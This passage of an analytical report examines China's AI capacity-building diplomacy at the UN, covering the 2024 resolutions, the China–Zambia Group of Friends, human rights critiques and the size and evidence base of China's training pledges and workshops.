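China's 2023 text on discrimination between people covers bias in data collection, algorithm design and product use, and it opposes the illegal collection of personal information. Yet none of the three documents contains the phrase "human rights" or mentions freedom of expression.

The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries that promotes internet freedom, made both central to its message to the Geneva meeting. Its statement, which members of its advisory network endorsed, describes governments and others using AI to "suppress dissent" and "enable unlawful surveillance", according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. The coalition asked states not to use or facilitate AI for arbitrary surveillance, censorship or the targeting of journalists. The word "facilitate" could cover a government that helps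 a company sell such a system abroad. CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* lists further demands, including human rights impact assessments, independent scrutiny and a way for people to seek redress.

Like China, the coalition wants more capacity-building, more cooperation among developing countries and a larger role for them in making the rules. The two disagree over what a government may do to its own people with AI.

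Free expression matters for AI governance because chatbots increasingly select and write what people read. Anzabi (2026), in *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, argues that governing these systems will affect what people can say, seek and know. A ministry that chooses a model for its schools also chooses what the model refuses to discuss. China's definition of digital sovereignty gives that choice to the state and does not cover whether pupils or teachers can find out about the refusals or challenge them.

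### Can sovereignty shield censorship and surveillance?

Critics worry that a government could use these principles to deflect complaints about repression. Suppose a government buys a facial recognition system to identify protesters, and its own law permits this. The supplier has complied with the Initiative, which requires it to "strictly abide by" the buyer's laws. The position paper lets the buyer choose its own products and requires other countries to respect non-interference in internal affairs. Neither document gives the protesters an obvious way to complain. China did oppose using AI to manipulate public opinion, but in a paragraph about protecting states from outside interference.

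China's domestic rules make the worry more concrete. Since August 2023, generative AI services offered to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", which limits political speech. The Freedom Online Coalition's member governments had this kind of influence in mind when they wrote in their 2025 *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* that "authoritarian interests" should not shape the rules for AI.

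Beijing's reply is partly that countries hold different values. According to 青原, the United States and Europe start from the individual, while developing countries see individual rights and the public interest as a unified whole and care more about the right to fair development. On this view, no country should push a single regulatory template on the rest. China also points to its record at the UN Human Rights Council, where it has initiated joint statements on using AI to promote the rights of children, women and people with disabilities. China Daily says the statements received broad support.

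The part about development has some force. In Geneva's session on human rights, Sonia Livingstone of the Scientific Panel listed the failure to obtain AI's benefits as a human rights risk in itself, according to the transcript in the UN's *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*. A patient who dies because they didn't get a diagnosis that AI could have provided has lost something more basic than privacy. But Livingstone also said that, in many everyday settings, the evidence of rights violations was much more compelling than the evidence of benefits. The joint statements also leave a gap, because a government can improve services for children or disabled people and still jail its critics.

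青原's account of what developing countries want is weaker. Linda Bonyo, founder of the African organisation Lawyers Hub, told the session that "human rights is individual rights" and spoke up for Kenyan gig workers managed by algorithms. A Dominican supreme court judge said that the real test of governance comes when a person believes an AI system has violated their rights. Morocco's minister wanted people to have a right to timely redress. A few speakers cannot represent the Global South, but they show that concern for individuals is not uniquely Western.

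The head of a research centre at India's National Law University in Delhi connected the two kinds of fairness. She warned of surveillance by both companies and governments, and argued that nobody could protect people's rights, especially in the Global South, while a few companies in a few countries held so much power. On this view, China is right that how AI is distributed between countries matters, but spreading it more evenly among governments would not be enough to protect people's rights.

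A right to choose products also does not cancel a state's other obligations. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, reminded the session that international human rights law is already binding, though a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. China signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has not ratified it. Still, a country can choose freely between Chinese and American AI and remain answerable for how its police use it. The right to choose protects a state from criticism only when it is combined with a broad reading of non-interference, under which any outside criticism counts as meddling.

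That reading is hard to reconcile with China's support for the UN. In the Action Plan, China asked all countries to fulfil their commitments under the Global Digital Compact, which include respect for human rights, and to support a Global Dialogue whose mandate also covers human rights. A government that objects to the sale of surveillance systems can cite both the Compact and the Dialogue's mandate.

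## How did capacity-building become China's main AI theme at the UN?

China made capacity-building its main AI theme at the UN in mid-2024, a few months after the United States had led a General Assembly resolution on safe AI. Chinese diplomats led a second resolution, this one on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and followed it with an action plan and a group of supportive states that China chairs with Zambia. The subject suited China because few governments would oppose it, and even the United States co-sponsored the Chinese resolution.

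### The American resolution of March 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted the American text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The US representative said her country had worked with more than 120 others on the wording, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

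Fifty-five states sponsored the draft at first, including Japan, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Zambia and much of Europe. China joined at the last minute, according to Bloomberg (2024), which counted more than 110 co-sponsors. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* gives 123.

Much of the text is about safeguards. It lists 17 measures for governments to encourage, including testing systems before release, reporting incidents, labelling AI-generated content and protecting personal data. The Assembly also called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. Like the Chinese text that followed, the resolution is non-binding and covers only civilian AI.

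This broad American resolution already devoted a paragraph to capacity-building, with seven points on funding, technology transfer, access to data and computing resources, and related help. China's diplomats took up that part and wrote a separate resolution about it, so China did not introduce the subject to the UN.

### The Chinese resolution of July 2024

The UN issued China's draft on 25 June 2024 with 28 sponsors. Half were African, and none belonged to the G7 or the European Union. Several, including Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, were under American sanctions at the time. Only four countries were among the first sponsors of both the American and Chinese drafts: Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia.

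The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 July, again without a vote, by which time the number of sponsors had grown to 143. The UN General Assembly's list includes the United States, Britain, Russia and every EU member except Lithuania. India, Mexico, Argentina and the Philippines are not on it, though a state can accept a text without sponsoring it. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) mentions four rounds of consultations. Its figure of over 140 countries "saying yes" can only refer to sponsors, since there was no vote.

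The UN General Assembly's Chinese-led resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) opens with the same commitment as the American one, to bridge AI and other digital divides "between and within countries". The two differ mainly in emphasis. The Chinese-led resolution has no detailed list of safeguards and no call to stop using systems that violate human rights. It has more about technical assistance, joint laboratories, workforce training, and "training courses, seminars and workshops". China's most specific later offers of help were for these courses, seminars and workshops.

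The Assembly addressed these requests to developed countries and to "developing countries in a position to do so". Under that wording, China could act as a donor while still counting itself among the developing countries. But the Assembly only "encourages" governments to help and sets no sums or deadlines. Technology transfer is to take place "on mutually agreed terms", so a company or government that owns a technology can refuse to share it.

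Negotiation probably softened some of China's preferred points. In its 2023 Initiative, Beijing had complained of "unilateral coercive measures". In the resolution, governments only noted with concern that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder AI development and cooperation. The United States could accept that wording because it regards its export controls as lawful. The Assembly also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", but only for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, so a government could still exclude a product it considers unsafe. The resolution mentions human rights several times, while the three Chinese policy documents of 2023 to 2026 do not mention them.

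China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, presented the two resolutions as complementary. He called the American one "more general", said China's focused on capacity-building, and thanked the United States for its positive role, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Although the two governments agreed on helping poorer countries, they still disagreed over policies affecting their own AI industries. Fu strongly criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

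### The Capacity-Building Plan of September 2024

Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All (the Capacity-Building Plan) in New York on 25 September 2024. He was speaking at a high-level meeting that China and Zambia held during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. Representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended, according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*, which contains the plan and an English version of the speech.

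The plan lists its five aims and ten actions separately, so the table puts each action under the aim it fits best.

| Aim | Actions China offered |
|---|---|
| Connect AI and digital infrastructure | Develop infrastructure and build joint laboratories |
| Use AI across the economy | Work together on AI models for fields such as health and farming; apply AI to climate and biodiversity; create a cooperation platform and open-source communities |
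| Improve AI literacy and train people | Run short and medium-term programmes; hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025; teach the public about AI |
| Improve data security and diversity | Develop language and data resources; improve data infrastructure |
| Keep AI safe, reliable and controllable | Exchange policies and share methods of testing, certification and regulation |

China's wording was firmest on training. The only two actions in which it said it "will" do something both concern training, and the ten workshops are the only item with a number and a deadline. For most of the actions, China said only that it "is ready to" cooperate, which depends on another country making a request and both sides agreeing on terms.

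Training was already the firmest part of China's offer in 2024, while infrastructure, which costs the most, was among the vaguest. This is probably because a ministry can organise a two-week seminar from its own budget, whereas a data centre needs land, electricity, a buyer and a lender.

Wang also said in the speech that countries should create a mechanism for AI governance within the UN. He argued that treating one's own values as the only standard creates "artificial divisions and barriers". He did not name anyone, but the complaint fits the democracies that were building AI agreements among themselves. Governments that came to the meeting to hear about training courses also heard a case against Western-led governance.

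### What China did with the theme in 2025

China took capacity-building to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva on 4 July 2025. Ambassador Chen Xu read a joint statement on behalf of more than 70 countries about using AI to improve accessibility, for instance by removing physical barriers or barriers to information. Xinhua's *China speaks for over 70 countries on promoting accessibility through AI* (2025) lists three proposals:

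- AI development should fully respect, promote and protect human rights.
- All countries and people should share the benefits.
- Developing countries should receive more financial and technical support.

The statement belongs to a series on AI and human rights that China began at the Council in 2023 with a statement on people with disabilities. The series therefore began before the 2024 resolution and slightly before Xi's Initiative. The third proposal brought capacity-building into the series, at a Council discussion on that subject. A joint statement is a weaker instrument than a resolution because its supporters do not need to negotiate with anyone who disagrees. The figure of 70 countries is therefore not evidence that support had halved since the Assembly's resolution.

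On 25 September 2025, exactly a year after Wang's announcement, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue in New York. Capacity gaps were already part of the Dialogue's mandate, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), so China could present its offer in terms that all member states had accepted.

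*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025) is organised around five principles from the Global Governance Initiative, a proposal for reforming international institutions that Xi launched earlier that month. The principles are sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real action. Ma cited sovereign equality in asking for developing countries to have a greater voice in AI, and the international rule of law in opposing "overstretching" the idea of national security. He included China's promise to carry out the 2024 resolution under real action.

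Ma said that in its first year the Capacity-Building Plan had "extensively empowered" fields from smart healthcare to disaster warning and had directly benefited people worldwide, but the speech included no example, country or number to support this. On training, Ma said only that China had organised "multiple" programmes, although the deadline for the ten workshops was three months away. Ma also promoted two newer projects: an initiative on using AI in industry, which China had announced two days before, and WAICO, China's proposed AI organisation. Capacity-building had become one of a growing number of Chinese initiatives, and each new one made it a little harder to tell which promise a particular course or laboratory fulfilled.

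### How the Group of Friends works

Wang had proposed the Group of Friends in the same speech as the Capacity-Building Plan. An informal group like this needs no treaty and cannot bind its members. It gives the organisers a regular audience and, when members agree, lets them issue a joint statement, which carries more weight than a national one.

The group first met in December 2024 and has grown since, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN*. The association, a state-backed federation of scientific societies, helps host the group's events. Neither its account nor those of the two co-chairs gives the number of members, so it is hard to know how many governments the group represents. People from more than 50 countries and international organisations attended the May 2026 meeting, but it was open to anyone,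 so they were not necessarily members.

Two of the meetings took place at UN headquarters just before the annual forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals. The 6 May 2025 meeting covered frameworks for cooperation. Fu told participants that China would defend developing countries' right to develop and use AI "on an equal footing" (Zhang, 2025, *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance*). Zambia's UN ambassador, Chola Milambo, said that AI capacity-building could not be approached in isolation.

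The meeting on 5 May 2026 was about engineering. Fu, who chaired it, said that the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China over two years, with nearly 200 representatives of member states. The figure of 200 probably covers only the workshops, because the May meeting alone drew over 120 people. Zhang (2026) reports in *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI* that the group also planned regional workshops in Africa and the Asia-Pacific with the UN's economic and social department. Participants would not have to travel to China, and the department could influence the programme.

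The meetings also promote Chinese AI. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, told the 2026 audience that China produced about 60 percent of the world's AI patents and that its open-source communities supported over 20 million developers. Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026) quotes Fu as saying that the workshops had let participants see the "dynamic momentum of AI development" for themselves. This is not improper, since most donors promote their own industries, but it makes training courses harder to distinguish from trade visits.

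Zambia has been an active co-chair. It sponsored both 2024 drafts from the start, which makes it a useful partner for China, which wants broad support. Its diplomats also repeatedly raise needs that workshops cannot meet. At the 2026 meeting, Milambo warned that gaps in computing power, data and financing could widen the divide between rich and poor economies, and said that capacity-building "is not a transfer, it is a partnership". *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event* (2026), from Zambia's UN mission, likewise stresses engagement based on national priorities.

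Another Zambian diplomat, Moses Jeres, was blunter at a Chinese briefing on 31 July 2026, saying that most African countries had ambition and talent but were held back by a lack of compute (China Daily, 2026). If he is right, the firmest part of China's offer addresses a secondary problem.

### The statement Zambia read in Geneva

Zambia's ambassador in Geneva, Eunice Luambia, spoke for the Group of Friends on 6 July 2026, immediately after Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China. In the United Nations transcript, her statement combines Chinese diplomatic positions with requests from countries that need help. The table sorts the statement's main points by whose known positions they most resemble, but it cannot show who drafted them.

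| Point in the statement | Closest match |
|---|---|
| Every country has an equal right to develop AI and to safeguard its "technological sovereignty" | China |
| Governments should keep global supply chains stable | China |
| States should refrain from unilateral economic measures that breach international law | China, and many developing countries |
| AI suppliers should obey the laws of the countries where people use their products | China |
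| Developers should share open-source software and open models | Both |
| The Dialogue should put capacity-building at its centre and assess current gaps | Recipients |
| Money, technology and skills should go "where the need is greatest" | Recipients |
| All parties should help build data centres, computing facilities and fast networks | Recipients, though China has offered to cooperate on this |

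The lines on sovereignty and suppliers are the most recognisably Chinese. China's 2023 Initiative asked suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws, and the statement's reference to technological sovereignty, national security and "development interests" closely follows a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. Supply chains are also a more obvious concern for a country cut off by American chip controls than for one that buys finished software.

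The wording of the line on unilateral economic measures comes almost directly from the 2030 Agenda, the development agreement that all UN members adopted in 2015. Governments were disputing a separate resolution on such measures well before AI became a major subject at the UN. In 2023 they had to vote on it in the General Assembly's economic committee, as the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 16 Resolutions, including on Achieving Gender Equality* records, and they took it up again in the Assembly's 2025 session. Many developing countries dislike sanctions for reasons of their own, so the line's appearance in a Zambian speech should not be attributed to Beijing.

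Even so, the Group went further here than China could in July 2024. The 2024 resolution needed American consent and expressed only mild concern about unlawful "actions". The Group did not need that consent, so it could name "unilateral economic measures" outright. According to the transcript, Luambia did not mention human rights, which the resolution mentions several times, though she did ask for AI models to be transparent, accountable and unbiased.

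The Group was more cautious than China about the UN's role. Chinese officials call the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. The Group gave it the "central coordinating role in international development cooperation", nearly the same words as in the 2024 resolution. Because development cooperation is narrower than AI governance, members that also work with the G7 or the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, could accept the phrase more easily.

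The requests for help are the most demanding part of the statement. Donors, including China, would have less freedom to favour friendly governments or promising markets if they directed money and technology to where the need is greatest. The Group also wanted the Dialogue to develop voluntary ways of financing capacity-building, and to promote the sharing of risk assessment tools and safety testing data. A small state with no testing laboratory would benefit from such data whichever country's models it used.

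These requests overlap with those Uruguay had just made for the much larger Group of 77 and China, which wanted capacity-building to "move beyond isolated training activities" and support universities, regulators and other institutions. So two groups close to Beijing asked for more than training courses on the same morning.

### Is there a second capacity-building resolution?

The General Assembly does not appear to have adopted another resolution devoted to AI capacity-building since July 2024. It has instead covered the subject in broader agreements, first the Global Digital Compact and then resolution 79/325. Chinese officials therefore still cite the 2024 resolution, and they have not had to renegotiate a consensus that might be harder to reach now.

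A vote in November 2026 suggests how hard it has become for governments to agree on AI governance at the UN. Russia introduced a draft on the subject in the General Assembly's economic committee, where all member states sit. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The committee's approval is only a recommendation to the full Assembly. The draft covered the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and support for the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, subjects on which governments had agreed without a vote the year before.

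*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presents the result as a success against Western opposition, but Western countries objected for different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, for the European Union, complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks in that process had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The draft may have won fewer votes than a Chinese or Zambian text would have, because of Russia's authorship and the state of its relations with the West, so the result is an imperfect guide to how a new capacity-building resolution would fare.

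Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the resources for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue, in New York.

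## How large is the training pledge, and what has earlier training achieved?

China has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, or about 1,000 a year, which is seven or eight per country. It is unclear whether the total includes the 200 training programmes that the press linked to Geneva. China has run AI workshops for foreign officials since September 2024, but the organisers have published much more about who attended than about what they learned. Researchers who studied older Chinese courses found out more about the contacts participants made and the political message they heard than about the skills they gained.

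### Are the 200 programmes and the 5,000 places the same pledge?

Xi Jinping announced the 5,000 training places on 17 July 2026 in Shanghai, eleven days after the Global Dialogue opened. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) calls them "opportunities" for AI training and seminars, while the Chinese term the foreign ministry later used is closer to "places". Someone who attends two seminars may therefore count twice towards the 5,000.

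Premier Li Qiang had announced the 200 programmes cited in the Geneva press report a year earlier, in July 2025, at a summit in Rio de Janeiro of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, according to the news site Emirates7. Li Ming, a spokesman for China's aid agency, repeated the promise on 30 December 2025, again saying China would do this "over the next five years", China Daily reported. The five years end in July 2030 if counted from the Rio announcement, or in December 2030 if counted from Li Ming's briefing.

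It is unclear how the two pledges relate. Xi's 5,000 places could simply be Li Qiang's 200 programmes counted in people. That would mean 40 programmes a year with 25 people in each, which is a normal size for such courses. A science ministry programme in Shanghai in April 2026 had 21 participants from 12 countries, according to CGAIG (2026), the Fudan University centre that helped set up the new global network. Three courses for women in Guangdong province, one of them on AI, had 77 trainees in total, or about 26 each, the state agency China News Service (2026) reported in June. But the match is only weak evidence that the pledges are the same, because any 200 ordinary courses would have room for about 5,000 people.

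Xi's 5,000 places are for AI alone, so any of the 200 programmes that deal only with the digital economy would not count towards them. A partial overlap seems most likely, with AI courses counting towards both pledges. China has promised to train about 10,000 people if the pledges are entirely separate and the programmes are of normal size, or 5,000 if they are the same pledge.

Some of the places may also go to activities that would have happened anyway. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China held a workshop at Peking University in September 2026 to start carrying out Xi's promise without delay, Xinhua reported. That workshop was the fourth in a series that began nearly two years before Xi's speech. Working out how much training the pledge adds would require knowing how many people China was already training each year.

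### How far would 1,000 places a year go?

An even split among some 130 developing countries would give each about 38 places over the five years. In Nauru, a Pacific island state of roughly 12,000 people that was represented at the Guangdong courses, that many places would cover a noticeable part of the civil service. Kenya would get about one place for every 500 public officers its own government aims to train by 2027.

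Other training schemes have larger totals or targets. UNESCO says it has trained more than 50,000 officials. The World Federation of Engineering Organizations hopes to train more than 100,000 engineers in Africa over ten years, its former president Gong Ke told the Group of Friends (Zhang, 2025, *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment*). The federation had begun with a five-day pilot course in Kenya that March.

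| Scheme | People | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI places | 5,000 | Five years from July 2026 | First workshop held in September 2026 |
| Kenya's public officers | 20,000 | By 2027 | Target |
| UNESCO's training of officials | More than 50,000 | To date | Completed, by UNESCO's count |
| Engineers in Africa | More than 100,000 | Ten years | Aim, with one pilot course by May 2025 |

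These totals aren't directly comparable, because the courses differ in length and some of the figures are only targets. To meet its target, the engineers' federation would have to train 10,000 people a year, ten times China's annual number, and the target itself is little evidence that it will. UNESCO's figure is the most informative because it counts officials who have already been trained, though it doesn't show what they can now do.

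Developing countries also have other offers. In September 2026 the African Development Bank, the UN Development Programme, Google and the government learning platform Apolitical launched free AI training for public officials across Africa, according to allAfrica's *UNGA81* (2026). Clingendael's *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (2026) describes a four-day online course that the Dutch institute gave to Southeast Asian officials. Online courses can take many more people at little extra cost. China's in-person courses cost more per head, but participants meet each other and see systems in use.

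For a small programme, how China distributes the places may matter more than how many there are. Its second workshop had 37 people from 35 countries, so nearly all of them were the only attendee from their government. One trained official can write a memo, but testing an AI system before a hospital buys it usually takes several people with different skills. If China gave the year's 1,000 places to 20 countries, each would get 50, enough to staff a small regulator. But more than a hundred governments would then get nothing that year, which would be awkward given China's promise of "AI for all".

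China also has not published a budget or a standard course length. The September workshop lasted six days, and the science ministry's April programme lasted fifteen. The 5,000 places would provide 30,000 days of training if each course lasted six days, or 75,000 if each lasted fifteen. China could teach part of the training online, since its 2024 Capacity-Building Plan mentions both online and in-person activities.

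It is also unclear who chooses the trainees. A foreign ministry may send a UN negotiator, while a digital ministry may send an engineer, and the two need different courses. If Chinese embassies choose, they may favour people already friendly to China. Any later survey would then show that trainees think well of the country, but not whether the course was the reason.

### Did China hold the ten workshops it promised?

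In September 2024, China promised ten AI workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. It said these would build on a first workshop held in Shanghai earlier that month, so the Shanghai workshop does not appear to count towards the ten.

The workshops that China numbers as a series are the easiest to check. *The Workshop on AI Capacity Building Seminar held in Shanghai* (2024), from Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (SHEITC), gives the dates of the first, and Geopolitechs reports the attendance figure from Foreign Minister Wang Yi's speech. China Daily covered the second. The third appears in the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025), and the fourth in Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026).

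| Workshop | Dates | Host | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3–6 September 2024 | China and the UN, in Shanghai | Nearly 40 countries |
| Second | Six days in the first half of 2025 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | 37 people from 35 countries |
| Third | Opened 20 October 2025 | East China Normal University, Shanghai | 20 countries |
| Fourth | 7–12 September 2026 | Peking University, Beijing | 37 countries |

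Only the second and third workshops took place between the promise and the deadline, which leaves eight of the promised ten unaccounted for. These may well have been held under other names, since the promise covered "workshops and seminars" in general and several Chinese ministries run courses for foreigners. For example, the science ministry's April programme was not part of the numbered series, and similar courses in 2025 would have counted toward the ten.

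Chinese officials have not made clear how many of the ten promised courses took place. Ma Zhaoxu spoke of "multiple" programmes in September 2025, and Fu Cong counted three workshops in May 2026, one of which predated the promise. In October 2026, China released a progress report on the Capacity-Building Plan at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. According to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described it as a systematic review of two years of results, experience and "vivid cases" and said that China had kept its word, but he gave no number of courses. The evidence therefore confirms two of the ten courses but does not show that China missed its target.

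The attendance figures don't add up either. After the first two workshops, Fu said they had brought together over 180 participants from more than 40 countries, according to the China Association for Science and Technology. Since 37 people attended the second, the first must have had more than 140. That is possible if countries sent several people each, or if Fu counted lecturers and Chinese hosts. But after the third workshop, Fu gave the total as "nearly 200" representatives of member states, which would mean the third added fewer than 20 people, even though they came from 20 countries. Fu's earlier total probably included everyone present, and the later one only foreign representatives.

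Even by the higher count, the series trained about 100 people a year in its first two years. To fill 1,000 places a year with workshops the size of the second one, China would need to hold about 27 a year, or one every two weeks. It can fill that many places only by counting or expanding courses run by other ministries, universities and provinces. If each of the 37 countries sent one person, the September workshop would have used less than one percent of the 5,000 places.

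The UN is involved in some of this work. In the UN's *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*, an official thanks China, Zhejiang province and Zhejiang University for supporting a workshop on AI for Africa and the Asia-Pacific. This looks like one of the regional workshops that Fu said China was planning with the UN. It may have been held in Zhejiang, since the official thanks the province, and in that case African participants still had to travel to China. A UN partner could make independent evaluation easier, because it could question trainees without the host present.

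### What do participants study?

Press accounts cover the opening speeches in more detail than the lessons. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates the ministry's AI affairs, used the third workshop to set out China's position on openness, fairness and the UN's role as "main channel". At the fourth, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin warned against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolise AI. Global Times reported that participants then had a week of discussions, site visits and exchanges.

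Liu also told them that capacity-building was meant to help developing countries acquire the "underlying capabilities" to develop on their own. That is a demanding goal for six days that include an opening ceremony and excursions. Participants can learn in that time what questions to ask a supplier, or how another government organises its data, but not how to train a model, which usually takes years of study.

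The longer and more specialised courses may come closer to that goal. The China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the country's domain names and has its own engineers, organised the science ministry's two-week programme. In April 2026 a course on AI and cybersecurity in Hong Kong drew nearly 40 officials, technical staff and company representatives from 16 countries and regions, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), the Beijing-based organisation that ran it. That total includes some participants from mainland China and Hong Kong.

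Other courses combine technology with tourism and culture. Between them, the women on the three Guangdong courses visited an exhibition on 40 years of China's economic reforms, watched robots perform a lion dance, and learned about tea and tai chi. They also saw a neutron research facility and heard how doctors use its technology to treat tumours. China News Service describes the three groups together, so it is unclear how much of this the AI group did. Most governments show visitors their culture, but these activities take time from a short course.

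### Do trainees gain skills?

There is little evidence on whether the AI workshops worked. Neither China nor the UN appears to have published an evaluation of them, and most of the recorded praise comes from participants whom Chinese state media interviewed or quoted from speeches. At the second workshop, the Kenyan official John Nusu Nwamanzi hoped to take home "valuable insights" in AI research and application. A Kenyan trainee in Guangdong said that her group would take its experience back to Kenya. Both were describing plans, which they may since have carried out.

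To measure skills, an evaluator would test trainees before and after the course, then ask six months later what they had used at work. Comparing them with similar people who did not attend would be even better. If a course has more qualified applicants than places, the organisers can draw lots for the places and follow both groups. With 40 courses a year, China could do this for a few of them at modest cost.

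The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports the UN Scientific Panel's view in November 2026 that training numbers "tell only part of the story". Countries also need relevant data, working institutions and the ability to evaluate AI systems. Many models perform much worse in underrepresented languages, and users can get round safety protections more easily in some of these languages. Officials can find such faults with test questions that native speakers help write. A good course might therefore end with each trainee testing a model, whether Chinese or American, in their own language on a task relevant to their ministry's work.

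China has set itself a similar standard. According to Guo, the progress report treats access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal. If so, China should judge its courses by what trainees' ministries can later do without Chinese help, which the number of places filled does not measure.

### Do the courses build lasting ties?

The evidence on personal ties is better, though little of it concerns AI. For her 2020 book *Shaping the Future of Power*, Lina Benabdallah, a political scientist at Wake Forest University in the United States, used fieldwork and interviews to study Chinese training programmes for African professionals such as military officers and journalists. Her central argument is that the relationships are themselves a source of Chinese power. Training puts African professionals in touch with Chinese colleagues and institutions, and it spreads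 Chinese ideas about how to do a job well.

Interviews are useful for learning how such relationships work and what people value in them, but less useful for establishing how common the relationships are or whether they later change a decision. Benabdallah also did her research before generative AI became a major subject of diplomacy. An officer who trains with a foreign army may stay in contact with it for a career, whereas an official who attends a six-day AI workshop may exchange a few messages and then change jobs.

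Some trainees value the contact. Saba Aliyeva, from Azerbaijan, said that the Guangdong programme was about culture, kindness and human connection as well as technology. A Palestinian trainee said that the women had come as students from different countries and would leave as friends and partners. Such remarks are common at closing ceremonies and don't show whether the ties lasted. A researcher could find out by asking the same women a year later whom they had contacted and why.

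Research in Ethiopia suggests that ties may depend on practical benefits. For a 2022 article in *The China Quarterly*, Maria Repnikova, a communication scholar at Georgia State University, used fieldwork and interviews to study the country's Confucius Institutes, China's language and culture centres. She described their appeal as "pragmatic enticement". Ethiopians came largely for opportunities such as scholarships and jobs with Chinese companies, and the appeal was weaker where those opportunities fell short.

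The finding comes from language students in one country, so it may not apply to officials on an AI course. If it does, trainees would stay in touch when the contact brings them something they can use, such as technical advice, computing time or a place on a longer course. Chinese companies could also benefit, because an official who has learned to use one company's system has a reason to buy it, even if nobody on the course tried to sell anything.

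### Do the courses change political views?

The best evidence on political content comes from *A Global South with Chinese Characteristics*, Niva Yau's 2024 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Yau analysed 1,691 files from China's Ministry of Commerce describing 795 training programmes for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic had moved the teaching online.

Yau concluded that China used the programmes to promote authoritarian government. The courses, including some on apparently technical subjects, presented the country's economic success as a result of its political system. Yau also found that participants had to report on their countries' earlier cooperation with other foreign governments in the field, and concluded that the training helped China collect intelligence. The teachers may only have wanted to know what their students had already learned,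 but the reports would be useful to Chinese diplomats in either case.

The sample is large and the files come from the organisers, so they are good evidence of what China planned to teach. They don't show whether anyone was persuaded, because the course descriptions don't record whether officials attended the online lectures on subjects such as the Communist Party, or agreed with them. The two years were also unusual because trainees could not visit Chinese cities or socialise with their hosts in person. In-person courses might be more persuasive because they include these experiences, or less persuasive if visitors see things they dislike.

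Political content has continued in at least some of the newer courses. In September 2026 a centre under China's aid agency, which had restated the promise of 200 programmes, brought people from 21 developing countries to Fujian province. They discussed the theory and practice of "Chinese modernisation", progress on Xi's Global Development Initiative and the growth of county economies, according to Xinhua. This was not an AI course, and a seminar on China's development would be expected to discuss China, but it does show what one of the agencies involved regards as normal training.

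For AI courses, the only evidence is speeches at the workshops, which cannot show whether the training changed anyone's mind. At the opening of the second workshop, Zambia's UN ambassador, Chola Milambo, praised China's "humility and generosity", but Zambia already co-chaired the Group of Friends with China. Renan Gaya, who directs data and AI work at Brazil's public management ministry, warned the fourth workshop that AI could create "new forms of technological dependence". But he also said that China helped others build their own capacity by sharing open models and knowledge, according to China Daily's *Harnessing AI to narrow world tech gap* (2026).

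Technical and political content are also harder to separate in AI than in a subject like rice farming. Someone teaching content moderation has to define what counts as harmful, and someone teaching data rules has to explain when the police may access data. China, for example, requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A teacher could present this requirement as one country's choice and compare it with the rules in Brazil or the European Union, or could present it as the way to make AI safe. The course title would be the same either way, so outsiders would need the teaching materials to know which version the trainees heard.

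## What do the Shanghai conference and China's new AI organization add?

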